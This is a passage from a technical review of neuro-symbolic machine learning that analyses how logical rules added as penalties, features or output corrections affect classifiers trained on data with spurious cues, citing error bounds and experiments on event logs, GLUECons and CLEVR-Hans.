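Another remedy is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. In a dataset with the pairs 0+1, 0+2 and 1+3, a network can classify the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. If it also has to predict the product, this mapping fails because it turns $0 \times 2 = 0$ into $1 \times 1 = 1$. Training on sums alone gave an F1 score of about zero for the digits with all three methods, and training on both tasks gave at least 98.3. This remedy requires a suitable second task with labels, which may not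 exist outside arithmetic.

Results on real driving scenes were less encouraging. The network had to identify 21 concepts, such as obstacles and traffic lights, and derive four possible actions from them. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Adding the entropy term instead raised the concept score only to 48.1.

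Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, aim to get by with far fewer annotations. Their network converts each image into a list of numbers, and each concept has a *prototype*, the average of these lists over a few labelled examples. The closer an image is to a concept's prototype, the higher that concept's probability:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

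where $z$ is the list for image $x$ and $m_c$ is the prototype of concept $c$. When an unlabelled image violates a rule, the correction depends on how near the image is to each prototype as well as on the violation. In one of their examples, with an image of a dog, the correction to "dog" has a size of about 2.0 and those to "cat", "duck" and "shark" have sizes of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005. In an ordinary network all four would be about 1.0.

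With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on the even-and-odd addition task and from 25% to 94% on another synthetic task. The method can also handle concepts without labelled examples, as long as each group of mutually exclusive concepts has examples of at least two. The theoretical argument assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster. A spurious cue could undermine this, because the average of a concept's labelled examples will include an irrelevant background if they all share it.

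Marconato and colleagues do not count Li and colleagues' method as a remedy for reasoning shortcuts because, they argue, it spreads probability over all concept combinations that satisfy the rule, including unintended ones. This did little harm in the experiment with rotated digits, because the concepts in the rule were the digit classes themselves and nine of the ten had labels. A later survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), concludes that finding an effective remedy without extensive annotation is still an open problem.

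### Rules that mention only labels

A classifier that labels images with dark water "shark and fish" and images with light water "neither" satisfies the rule "every shark is a fish" on every image.

To compare this with a classifier that uses the right evidence, suppose that every image in the running example shows either a shark or a seal, so the labels "shark" and "fish" are either both true or both false. The rule signal $r$ now comes from the animal's shape and the spurious cue $s$ from the colour of the water, with the same accuracies as before. A classifier that uses only $r$ gives both labels a probability of either 0.90 or 0.10. If the semantic loss treats the labels as independent, the forbidden combination "shark, not fish" has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ in either case. For a classifier that uses only $s$, this probability is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$.

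| Classifier | Semantic loss, training and use | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ only | 0.094 | 90% | 90% |
| $s$ only | 0.049 | 95% | 50% |

The classifier that relies entirely on the cue has a lower penalty because it is more confident. The penalty also stays the same when the cue stops predicting the label, so a developer monitoring the penalty in use would not notice the change.

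A rule of this kind can have an effect if the network predicts the two labels from different evidence. Suppose it predicts "shark" from the water and "fish" from the shape. For a seal in dark water, it might give "shark" a probability of 0.95 and "fish" 0.10. Because these add up to more than 1, the penalty acts mainly on the consequent, raising "fish" twice as strongly as it lowers "shark" on the log-odds scale. It therefore mostly spreads the error from "shark" to "fish".

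Li and colleagues tested a label-only rule under a change of data source. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, with and without a rule that the total probability of the machine classes must be either 0 or 1, and so must the total for the animal classes. When they tested it on photographs from another collection, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 35.4% with the rule and from 65.8% to 32.6% without it. The rule raised accuracy slightly on both collections, but the drop was about 33 percentage points either way.

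A classifier that relies on the cue can violate a rule that connects the input to the label. The classifier that uses only $s$ violates the rule "the label is the one that $r$ indicates" on 14% of the training examples and 50% of the examples after deployment. The developer can measure both rates without knowing any correct labels.

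## Error bounds for penalties and for corrections at prediction time

How often a classifier violates a rule also determines whether correcting its predictions will lower the loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2023) prove this for classifiers that choose one of several labels in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, and also derive error bounds for penalty terms.

In their set-up, a rule gives each input $x$ a set $C(x)$ of permitted labels. For a classifier $f$ with probabilities $P_f$, they define

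$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - P_f(y \mid x)\big], \qquad V(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - P_f(C(x) \mid x)\big], \qquad V_{\text{true}} = P\big(y \notin C(x)\big)$$

The risk $R$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels, and the violation $V$ is the average probability that it gives to forbidden ones. The noise rate $V_{\text{true}}$ is the share of inputs whose correct label the rule forbids, and a rule is noisy if its noise rate is above zero. In the running example, the rule permits only the label that $r$ indicates, so its noise rate is 0.10. The logarithmic versions of $R$ and $V$ are $R_{\text{CE}}$, the average loss in the earlier tables, and $V_{\text{CE}}$, the average semantic loss.

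### The cost and the benefit of a penalty

Let $f_w$ be the classifier that minimises $R + wV$. Then $f_0$ has the lowest risk and $f_\infty$ the lowest violation, and

$$R(f_0) \;\le\; R(f_w) \;\le\; R(f_0) + w\,\big[V(f_0) - V(f_\infty)\big]$$

The left inequality holds by definition. The right one holds because $R + wV$ is no higher for $f_w$ than for $f_0$, and the violation $V$ is no lower for $f_w$ than for $f_\infty$. So with unlimited data, a penalty can't lower the risk and may raise it.

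A penalty can favor a classifier with higher risk even if the rule is always correct. Suppose an image shows a shark and the rule permits "shark" and "trout". One classifier assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "shark", 0.1 to "trout" and 0.3 to "seal", while another assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If these are the only two classifiers available, a penalty weight above 0.5 selects the second, which has a lower violation (0.1 instead of 0.3) but a higher risk (0.5 instead of 0.4).

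The benefit comes when labelled data are limited. The violation of $f_w$ is at most $1/w + V(f_\infty)$, so the penalty excludes every classifier that violates the rule more than this, and a smaller set of candidates leaves less room for overfitting. With $m$ labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled ones, the bound for the trained classifier $\hat f_w$ is approximately

$$R(\hat f_w) \le R(f_0) + w\,[V(f_0) - V(f_\infty)] + \mathfrak{R}_m(\mathcal{F}_w) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

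with probability at least $1 - 6\delta$. Here $\mathcal{F}_w$ is the set of remaining candidates and $\mathfrak{R}_m$ is its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best candidate can fit random noise on $m$ inputs.

The guaranteed benefit can be small. A violation never exceeds 1, so the argument excludes nothing until $w$ is above 1. Wang and colleagues work out the case of a linear classifier and a rule that removes one label entirely. With ten labels, their formula lowers the limit on complexity by at most 2.6%.

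In the running example, the lowest-risk classifier on the training data always predicts $s$ with full confidence. It differs from the earlier optimum because $R$, unlike cross-entropy, does not penalize overconfidence. Its risk is 0.05 and its violation is 0.14. A classifier that always predicts $r$ has a risk of 0.10 and a violation of zero. Training switches from $s$ to $r$ at $w = 5/14 \approx 0.36$, where the upper bound, $0.05 + (5/14) \times 0.14 = 0.10$, equals the risk of always predicting $r$.

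These results assume that the data come from the same distribution in training and in use, so the increase in risk from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as a drawback. But the same switch lowers the risk in use from 0.50 to 0.10. When the training data contain a spurious correlation, the classifier may work in use only because of the bias that a penalty introduces.

Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, allow the training labels to be wrong as well as the rule. If the rule has weight $\lambda$ in the loss and the labels have weight $1-\lambda$, their bound on the risk is roughly

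$$(1-\lambda)\,Q_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, Q_{\text{rule}} + \text{terms that shrink with more data}$$

where $Q_{\text{rule}}$ is the risk after learning from the rule alone and $Q_{\text{labels}}$ the risk after learning from the labels, with the rule as a regulariser. A rule can replace some of the labelled data. If the target risk is 0.1 and $Q_{\text{rule}}$ is 0.2, they set $\lambda = 0.5$, and the required number of labelled examples falls to about a quarter, up to constant factors and provided that $Q_{\text{labels}}$ is at most 0.2.

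They also show that where a very wide network has no labelled examples near an input, the rule alone determines its output. This supports computing the penalty on unlabelled inputs unlike any in the training data. However, their inputs also all come from one distribution. In the running example, the labels are correct and the cue predicts them better than the rule does, so a bound computed on the training distribution does not show that the cue is spurious.

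### When a correction lowers the loss

To correct a trained classifier, Wang and colleagues subtract $\beta$ from the score of every forbidden label. With two labels, this is the same as the bonus $\beta\,r$. Call the corrected classifier $f^\beta$. They prove that some $\beta > 0$ lowers the cross-entropy risk if and only if

$$V(f) > V_{\text{true}}$$

so the classifier has to violate the rule more than the correct labels do. The proof rests on a simple derivative:

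$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\big[R_{\text{CE}}(f) - R_{\text{CE}}(f^\beta)\big] = V(f^\beta) - V_{\text{true}}$$

The violation of $f^\beta$ falls as $\beta$ rises. The loss therefore falls until the corrected classifier violates the rule exactly as much as the correct labels do, then rises. For a rule without noise, the best correction is infinitely strong and lowers the loss by $V_{\text{CE}}(f)$.

On the training data of the running example, the ordinary classifier gives the forbidden label a probability of 0.0058 when $r$ and $s$ agree and 0.679 when they conflict. Its violation is

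$$0.86 \times 0.0058 + 0.14 \times 0.679 = 0.100$$

This equals the noise rate, so every correction raises the loss on these data. With $\beta = 2$, for example, the loss rises from 0.119 to 0.191.

The match arises because a classifier whose probabilities equal the true frequencies violates every rule exactly as much as the labels do. So on data like the training data, a correction can help only a classifier that has not yet learned the information in the rule. A network that relies on $s$ alone has a violation of 0.176, so a correction does help it. But the best correction on such data is $\beta = 2.197$, which is less than the cue's weight of 2.944, so the network's predicted labels stay the same.

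In use, $r$ and $s$ conflict half the time, and the ordinary classifier's violation becomes

$$0.50 \times 0.0058 + 0.50 \times 0.679 = 0.342$$

The rule's noise rate is still 0.10, so a correction now helps. The theorem applies here because it covers a fixed classifier on any single distribution, as long as both rates come from that distribution. Another result from Wang and colleagues guarantees that no $\beta$ up to about 3.3 increases the loss in use, though the actual limit is about 5.7.

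The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. A correction with $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the loss in use, but accuracy stays at 50% until $\beta$ exceeds 0.747. For the risk $R$, the paper gives a separate sufficient condition, which weights each violation by the classifier's probability for the correct label. This condition holds in use and fails on the training data, so it leads to the same conclusion here.

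The derivative also suggests a way to choose $\beta$ without labels from deployment. The developer measures the violation on unlabelled inputs and raises $\beta$ until the violation falls to the rule's known error rate. In the running example, this gives $\beta \approx 2.14$ and a loss of 0.545, the lowest any bonus can reach.

This method works only if the rule is as accurate in use as it was before. Suppose the rule signal fails instead, so that $r$ is right 50% of the time and $s$ is still right 95% of the time. The two signals again conflict in half the cases and the violation is again 0.342, but now the noise rate is 0.50 and every correction does harm. We can tell from the violation that the signals disagree more than they used to, but not which has failed. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that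 incorrect or overly strict rules may degrade performance. They call for research on how the benefits outside the training distribution depend on whether the encoded knowledge is valid there.

### Corrections during training and combinations with a penalty

If the rule has no noise and the correction is infinitely strong, training with the correction in place minimises

$$R_{\text{CE}}(f) - V_{\text{CE}}(f)$$

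whereas a penalty leads training to minimise $R_{\text{CE}}(f) + w\,V_{\text{CE}}(f)$. This is the same difference in sign that appeared with semantic conditioning, and it again leaves the network freer to violate the rule. The rule in the running example is noisy, but the effect is similar. With a bonus of 2 during training, the network's own violation on the training data, before the bonus, rises from 0.100 to 0.167.

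Wang and colleagues prove that, for a rule without noise, correcting during training gives a loss at least as low as correcting afterwards. This order can reverse under a distribution shift. In the running example with a bonus of 2, correcting during training gives a lower loss on the training data but, as calculated earlier, a higher loss in use.

A correction can also make up for the bias of a penalty. Let $f$ be the ordinary classifier, and suppose that a correction of strength $\beta$ improves it. Training with both the correction and a semantic-loss penalty then gives a lower loss than $f$ if

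$$w < \frac{V_{\text{CE}}(f) - \beta\,V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{CE}}(f^\beta)} - 1$$

For instance, if a rule has no noise and $f$ gives the permitted labels a total probability of 0.58 on every input, a correction with $\beta = 3$ allows any penalty weight up to about 14. But a strong correction leaves few violations for the penalty to act on, so the penalty does less to prevent overfitting. On the training data of the running example, no weight meets the condition, because no correction improves the ordinary classifier there.

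If the developer instead trains with a penalty and adds the correction afterwards, a strong penalty can make the correction useless. For a noisy rule, Wang and colleagues prove that this happens once

$$w \ge \frac{1}{V_{\text{true}} - V(f_\infty)}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. This gives $w \ge 10$ in the running example. With the semantic-loss penalty from the previous calculations, the violation on the training data is $0.100/(1+w)$, which is below the noise rate for every positive weight, so a correction never helps there. In use it is $0.342/(1+w)$, and a correction helps as long as $w$ is below about 2.4. At $w = 1$, adding a correction of 0.73 lowers the loss in use from 0.534 to 0.509.

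### Theory for data that differ from the training data

No published error bound appears to cover logical rules under a spurious correlation. There are bounds for learning in general on shifted data. For example, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) derives one that covers changes in the inputs and in how the labels depend on them.

The closest analysis of rules is by Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. They combine a main network with additional detectors through rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon", and each detector contributes a weighted vote to the prediction. They analyze average accuracy over ordinary images and images altered by an attacker, assuming that the models' errors are independent given the label within each group.

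In a simple case, the main network is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on altered ones. There are $n$ detectors for features that imply the sign and $n$ for features that the sign implies. Each detector gives its evidence with probability $\alpha$ when it should and $\epsilon$ when it should not. The average accuracy is then at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha - \epsilon)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this is 51% for $n = 1$ and 97% for $n = 5$. In an experiment, the rules raised accuracy on physically altered stop signs from 5% to 87.5%, and accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at 100%. The attacks targeted the main network, not the detectors.

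This theory assumes that the vote weights are optimal for the mix of ordinary and altered images, which is a different situation from an unforeseen shift. If a developer in the running example could train on an equal mix of the original data and labelled data collected during use, the cue would be right only 72.5% of the time. Its weight would fall from 2.944 to 0.969, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way would already follow $r$.

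Two other papers study constraints that target the cue itself. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) considers rules about which features a model may rely on, such as "ignore the background". One of its bounds implies that a model that satisfies such a rule on enough sampled inputs will also mostly satisfy it on new ones. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tests penalties that make a network's internal representation statistically independent of the cue, either overall or among examples with the same label. Neither version was best on all three of its synthetic datasets, because the right one depends on how the cue came to be correlated with the label.

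The table compares the three injection points on the running example. The adjustments and the penalty assume that the network can already compute $r$ or receives it as a feature.

| Classifier | Violation in training | Violation in use | Accuracy in use | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only, no rule | 0.176 | 0.500 | 50% | 1.524 |
| Rule feature | 0.100 | 0.342 | 50% | 0.790 |
| Output adjustment of 2, in training and in use | 0.100 | 0.342 | 50% | 0.790 |
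| Output adjustment of 2, added after training | 0.032 | 0.112 | 90% | 0.546 |
| Semantic-loss penalty, $w = 1$ | 0.050 | 0.171 | 90% | 0.534 |

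## An experiment that tests all three injection points on business process records

De Santis and colleagues, whose hospital rules appear in the examples above, compared their three ways of adding rules using *event logs*. An event log records the steps of a business process case by case, with times and other details. The classifier uses the first steps of a case to predict how it will end.

The experiment used four public logs. In the Sepsis log, the cases are hospital patients and the label is whether the patient went to intensive care. BPIC2012 and BPIC2017 contain loan applications to a Dutch bank, and the label is whether the bank accepted them. Traffic Fines contains fines that people either paid in full or left to debt collection. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa et al., 2017) lists 782 cases for Sepsis, 4,685 for BPIC2012, 31,413 for BPIC2017 and 129,615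 for Traffic Fines.

De Santis and colleagues wrote six rules for each log. They trained two kinds of sequence network: an LSTM, which processes the steps one by one and keeps a running memory, and a Transformer, which compares all the steps with one another. They trained each version from five random starting points.

Their test set consisted of a random sample of cases and a set of *compliant* cases, in which the consequents of all applicable rules held and agreed with the label. Compliant cases made up 43.92% of the training data for BPIC2017, 13.09% for BPIC2012, and either 3.18% or 4.55% for Sepsis (the paper gives both figures).

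### Large gains on one log, small gains on the others

The table shows the F1 scores in percent, with the LSTM first and the Transformer second.

| Version | Sepsis | BPIC2012 | BPIC2017 | Traffic Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 71.61 / 73.66 | 52.49 / 56.15 | 64.04 / 68.93 | 77.27 / 78.23 |
| Plain network with rule features | 70.49 / 67.01 | 51.80 / 58.83 | 62.20 / 65.77 | 77.05 / 74.90 |
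| Plain network with semantic loss | 69.70 / 67.66 | 53.08 / 60.98 | 64.34 / 68.28 | 77.46 / 78.83 |
| LTN without rules | 71.31 / 74.54 | 53.61 / 57.51 | 70.85 / 74.21 | 76.53 / 76.94 |
| LTN with rules at all three points | 91.18 / 92.06 | 62.59 / 61.41 | 75.10 / 75.40 | 79.89 / 80.19 |

Adding rules to the logic tensor network (LTN) raised F1 on every log, by 17.5 to 19.9 points on Sepsis and 1.2 to 9.0 points on the others. On BPIC2017, most of the improvement over the plain Transformer came from replacing cross-entropy with the LTN loss, which raised F1 from 68.93 to 74.21. The rules then added 1.19 points.

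Adding rule features to the plain network lowered its F1 in seven of eight comparisons. Adding the semantic loss raised F1 in five and lowered it in three. The best result with the semantic loss, 60.98 on BPIC2012 with the Transformer, was close to the 61.41 that the LTN reached with all the rules.

On Sepsis, however, the semantic loss scored more than 20 points lower than the LTN, although both train the network through a penalty for breaking rules. Different penalty strengths may explain the gap. In an LTN, a rule has the same weight as each of the two data axioms. Developers choose the weight of a semantic loss themselves, and De Santis and colleagues don't give the value they used in their description of the experiment.

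### Which kind of rule made the difference

De Santis and colleagues also trained the LTN Transformer with only some of the rules. Output refinement, which uses rules with the label in the consequent, helped most. Feature expansion, their version of rule features, did little. Parallel constraints, the rules that do not contain the label, slightly improved the results when combined with output refinement.

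De Santis and colleagues did not report results for parallel constraints alone, although the paper's main claim about spurious correlations concerns these rules. They credit the rules with preventing the classifier from overfitting to rule-breaking patterns "that accidentally correlate with the outcome". But the fixed functions they report using for these rules cannot have this effect, as the earlier gradient calculation showed. The slight improvement could also be due to chance, since the F1 of the full Transformer version had a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points across the five runs, depending on the log.

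It is also unclear how output refinement differs from a penalty term. De Santis and colleagues write that output refinement rules modify the network's outputs, so that timely antibiotics, for example, lower the predicted risk of complications. But they also say that their method adds the rules during training, and they deliberately left out hard corrections after prediction. If nothing changes the scores at prediction time, output refinement is just an LTN axiom that mentions the label. In that case, the experiment compared rule features with two kinds of penalty term and did not test an output adjustment.

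### A test set selected by the rules

De Santis and colleagues excluded hard corrections because such a correction "acts as an oracle". This is true on the compliant cases, but only because of how they selected those cases. When a rule about the outcome applies to a compliant case, its consequent matches the label, so replacing the network's prediction with the consequent always gives the right answer. A plain network with this correction would have been a useful baseline for measuring how much of the 92.06 on Sepsis comes from simply obeying the rules.

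Selecting cases this way can make even a worthless rule look good. Suppose a rule applies to every case and is right half the time. If 61.9% of the test cases are ones where the rule is right and the rest are drawn at random, the rule is right on 81% of the test set.

The 61.9% figure is the share of compliant BPIC2012 test cases in a companion paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (De Santis, Park and Zanichelli, 2026). The paper tests a related method on the same four logs, using a test set enriched with compliant cases and an ordinary one made up of the most recent 20% of cases. The table shows how many F1 points the method gained over the plain network, again with the LSTM first.

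| Log | Gain on the ordinary test set | Gain on the enriched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5.23 / 1.83 | 16.70 / 12.70 |
| BPIC2012 | 4.81 / 10.26 | 6.36 / 8.62 |
| BPIC2017 | 1.20 / 1.42 | 9.25 / 6.93 |
| Traffic Fines | 1.27 / 0.38 | 0.84 / 1.59 |

On Sepsis and BPIC2017, the gains are much smaller on the ordinary test set than on the enriched one. With the LSTM, accuracy on Sepsis rose by 9.97 points on the enriched set and by 0.70 points on the ordinary one. Compliant cases make up 32.3% of the enriched set, so correcting the predictions for 31% of them would account for the whole 9.97 points even if no other predictions changed. BPIC2012 is better evidence for the rules because its gains are about as large on the ordinary set as on the enriched one.

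The enriched test set represents a realistic situation where an organisation starts to enforce a rule it used to ignore. If the rule is right in the new setting, a classifier that has learned it will do better than one trained only on the old records. But neither paper planted a misleading cue or measured whether the plain networks relied on one. The networks' errors on compliant cases could just as well come from there being so few of them in the training data.

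Some of the rules came from a statistical search. If that search included the test cases, the rules would also have carried information from the test set into training. Neither paper specifies which cases the search used.

### Unweighted rules can ruin a classifier

The companion paper also shows how badly rules can go wrong. These are the F1 scores on its ordinary test set.

| Version | Sepsis | BPIC2012 | BPIC2017 | Traffic Fines |
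|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 70.59 / 73.80 | 52.44 / 51.86 | 69.47 / 70.74 | 66.93 / 67.34 |
| LTN without rules | 69.10 / 66.79 | 53.18 / 55.40 | 69.71 / 70.74 | 67.31 / 67.27 |
| LTN with unweighted rules | 18.79 / 19.18 | 45.00 / 33.82 | 66.27 / 66.09 | 46.35 / 41.78 |
| LTN with weighting and pruning | 75.82 / 75.63 | 57.25 / 62.12 | 70.67 / 72.16 | 68.20 / 67.72 |

(The paper's text gives 70.59 for the last version on Sepsis, but according to its tables this is the plain LSTM's score. The Transformer's BPIC2017 results in the first two rows are identical down to the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.)

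Unweighted rules lowered F1 on every log compared with the LTN without rules, including by about 50 points on Sepsis. With weighting and pruning, the same starting set of rules improved on both the plain network and the LTN without rules.

This is hard to reconcile with the first paper, whose four-stage procedure does not include weighting or pruning. Its LTN with rules reached 91.18 and 92.06 on the enriched Sepsis test set, while the companion paper's LTN with unweighted rules reached 37.52 and 30.38 on a test set of the same kind. The rules may have differed, since the share of compliant training cases also differs between the papers (43.92% and 62.7% for BPIC2017, for example). The first paper also left cases that break the rules out of part of its loss. Neither paper isolates the details that made the same framework's results on the same log range from a large gain to a collapse.

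### Vacuous satisfaction or overruled labels?

De Santis and colleagues attribute the collapse to vacuous satisfaction. They argue that an LTN maximises the overall truth of its axioms, so it can exploit logical shortcuts instead of learning useful patterns. Alternatively, the rules' consequents may have outweighed the labels.

Several things favour the alternative. The antecedents in their examples are facts such as a patient's age or waiting time, which training cannot change, and the predicted outcome appears only in the consequents. As Badreddine and colleagues illustrate, cases with a false antecedent raise a rule's average truth degree, but the rule does not affect the prediction in those cases. If the rules had been true mainly because their antecedents were false, the classifier should have performed much like the LTN without rules, whose F1 with the LSTM was 69.10.

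The accuracy figures also suggest that something pushed the predictions strongly towards intensive care. Teinemaa and colleagues report that 14% of the patients in the Sepsis log went to intensive care. Predicting "no intensive care" for everyone would be right about 86% of the time, but the LSTM version with unweighted rules had an accuracy of 21.36%, so it was wrong in 78.64% of cases. If the test set has a similar share of intensive-care patients, missing all of them would explain errors in only about 14% of cases. The classifier would then have wrongly predicted intensive care for at least about three quarters of the other patients.

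An LTN can easily produce such errors. Take a patient who did not need intensive care, although $k$ rules apply and each predicts it. Let $P$ be the predicted probability of intensive care. With $p=2$ and each rule averaged over all patients, this patient's contribution to the sum inside the loss is proportional to

$$\frac{P^2}{0.86} + k\,(1-P)^2$$

The first term comes from the label and has 0.86 in the denominator because its axiom averages only over patients who did not go to intensive care. The sum is lowest at $P = k/(k + 1.163)$, which is 0.46 for one rule, 0.63 for two and 0.72 for three. Two rules are therefore enough to push the prediction to the wrong side of 0.5 even when the label is correct.

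As a rough check, suppose all the compliant cases added to the enriched test set are intensive-care patients. A classifier that predicted intensive care for everyone would then have an accuracy of about $0.323 + 0.677 \times 0.14 = 42\%$ on this set and 14% on the ordinary one. The reported accuracies are 39.91% and 34.55% on the enriched set and 21.36% and 21.69% on the ordinary one.

This evidence is circumstantial, because neither paper's evaluation lists the six Sepsis rules, and some of the rules could predict the opposite outcome. De Santis and colleagues may also use "vacuous satisfaction" more loosely, for any solution that makes the rules true without learning from the data. A classifier that predicts intensive care for nearly everyone would fit. But the rules would then be true because their consequents are true, and the obvious remedy would be to give them less weight or correct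 them.

### Weighting and pruning

The companion paper's method has two stages. In the first, which lasts five epochs (passes through the training data), the loss is

$$L = 1 - \big(0.8\;\mathrm{Sat}_{\text{data}} + 0.2\;\mathrm{Sat}_{\text{rules}}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Sat}_{\text{data}}$ and $\mathrm{Sat}_{\text{rules}}$ are the combined truth degrees of the data axioms and of the rules. With six rules and two data axioms, an unweighted LTN has three times as many terms for rules as for data, so this is a large change.

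The method then computes a score for each rule $i$ on the validation set:

$$g_i = \bar s_i \; e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s_i)}$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the rule's average truth degree under the current classifier, $\mathrm{Var}(s_i)$ is its variance across cases, and $\lambda$ is 1 or 2. The method drops every rule that scores below a threshold $\tau$ and trains for another 50 epochs with the remaining rules.

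This score cannot detect vacuous satisfaction. With $\lambda = 2$, a rule that applies to 4% of cases scores 0.89 even if the classifier contradicts it in all of them, because the rule is true in the other 96%, where its antecedent is false. A second rule applies to half of the cases, and the classifier obeys it in 80% of those. It is true in 90% of cases overall but scores only 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the method would keep the first rule and drop the second.

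De Santis and colleagues did not test weighting and pruning separately, so their results do not show which of the two prevented the collapse. If the collapse occurred because the rules outweighed the labels, the lower weight alone might have prevented it.

Both steps can backfire when the training data contain a spurious correlation. An LTN for the running example has two data axioms and one rule, which says that the label is the one $r$ indicates. Without weights and with $p=2$, the best classifier gives $r$'s label a probability of 55% when the signals conflict, so it follows the rule and is 90% accurate in use. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability falls to 45%, so the classifier follows the cue and is 50% accurate in use.

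The second stage could bring the rule back, because it returns to the unweighted loss for the ordinary test set. (For the enriched set, the text keeps the weights, although the printed algorithm drops them.) But this can happen only if pruning keeps the rule, and the developer chooses $\tau$ on validation data. In the running example, those data contain the cue, so dropping the rule would raise validation accuracy. Like KENN's learned rule weights, pruning can therefore discard a correct rule when the data are misleading.

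### Hard corrections on nine other tasks

*GLUECons*, an earlier benchmark by Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023), includes the hard corrections that De Santis and colleagues left out. Its nine tasks involve text, images and puzzles, and each has logical constraints on the outputs. In one task, if the network predicts that $x$ works for $y$, then $x$ must be a person and $y$ an organisation.

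They compared two penalty methods with a correction at prediction time. The *primal-dual* method adjusts the weight of each constraint's penalty during training, raising it to enforce constraints that the network violates. The *sampling loss* is a version of the semantic loss that estimates the probability of satisfying a rule from random samples. The correction uses *integer linear programming* to find the most probable combination of outputs that satisfies every constraint. Results for five of the tasks, as changes in accuracy or F1, were:

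| Task | Without constraints | Primal-dual | Sampling loss | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74.00 | +0.25 | +0.55 | +8.90 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 74.77 | +2.17 | +2.54 | +4.03 |
| People, organisations and their relations | 90.15 | −1.00 | −0.30 | +3.02 |
| Marking where names begin and end | 89.56 | +0.97 | −0.17 | +0.61 |
| Reading digits, with only their sums as labels | 9.01 | +89.39 | +89.55 | −2.11 |

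The correction gave the best results on most tasks. It failed on the digits, where the original network was no better than chance. A correction can only use the network's own probabilities, which contained almost no information about the digits. The penalty methods used the constraint that the digits must add up to the given sum as a source of training labels, and this was enough to reach about 98% accuracy.

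In most of the nine tasks, the constraints come from definitions or from the structure of the answer, so the correct labels rarely violate them. The correction's success therefore fits the theory of Wang and colleagues. The constraints also mostly relate outputs to one another, and Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues did not plant a cue that fails at test time. Their ranking of the methods may not hold for fallible rules that link an input to a label, such as the one about antibiotics.

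A penalty can reduce violations without improving accuracy. In the task about people and organisations, the sampling loss lowered the violation rate from 20.3% to 16.7%, but F1 fell slightly. Violations sometimes increased, as in the questions about cause and effect, where the primal-dual method raised the rate from 8.6% to 11.4%, although accuracy improved by 2.17 points. The correction always reduces violations to zero, but it requires some extra computation, which raised the time per prediction in the sentence task from 10.7 to 14.3 milliseconds.

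Constraints that add outside knowledge helped more when training data were scarce. In the task about people and organisations, the correction gained 3.02 points with all the data and 8.86 with a fifth of it. Combining a penalty with a correction had mixed effects. In the sentence task with a tenth of the data, the primal-dual penalty alone gained 3.25 points, the correction alone 7.75 and the two together 10.1. In the task about people and organisations with all the data, adding the primal-dual penalty reduced the correction's gain from 3.02 to 1.64 points.

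## Results when the training data are confounded, poisoned or corrupted

The two process-record papers include no planted misleading cue, so their results can't show whether rules overcome one. In several other experiments, researchers deliberately damaged the training data. Stammer and colleagues ran the most direct test by planting cues in the training data and removing them at test.

### Planted cues in CLEVR-Hans

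Their dataset, CLEVR-Hans, consists of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes with 3,000 training scenes each.

| Class | Definition | Planted cue in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
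| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

The validation scenes contain the same cues. In the test scenes, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with planted cues.

Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with a neuro-symbolic model that has two modules. The first lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second predicts the class of the scene from this list. They trained each model with and without guidance on what to focus on. The table shows accuracy in percent.

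| Model | Hans3, validation | Hans3, test | Hans7, validation | Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| Plain network, told which objects matter | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| Neuro-symbolic model, told which attributes matter | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the plain network lost 29 points when the cues disappeared. Most of its errors came from the grey cube and few from the metal sphere. Specifying which objects matter hardly helped, because the cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a network can base its prediction on the right object and still use its colour.

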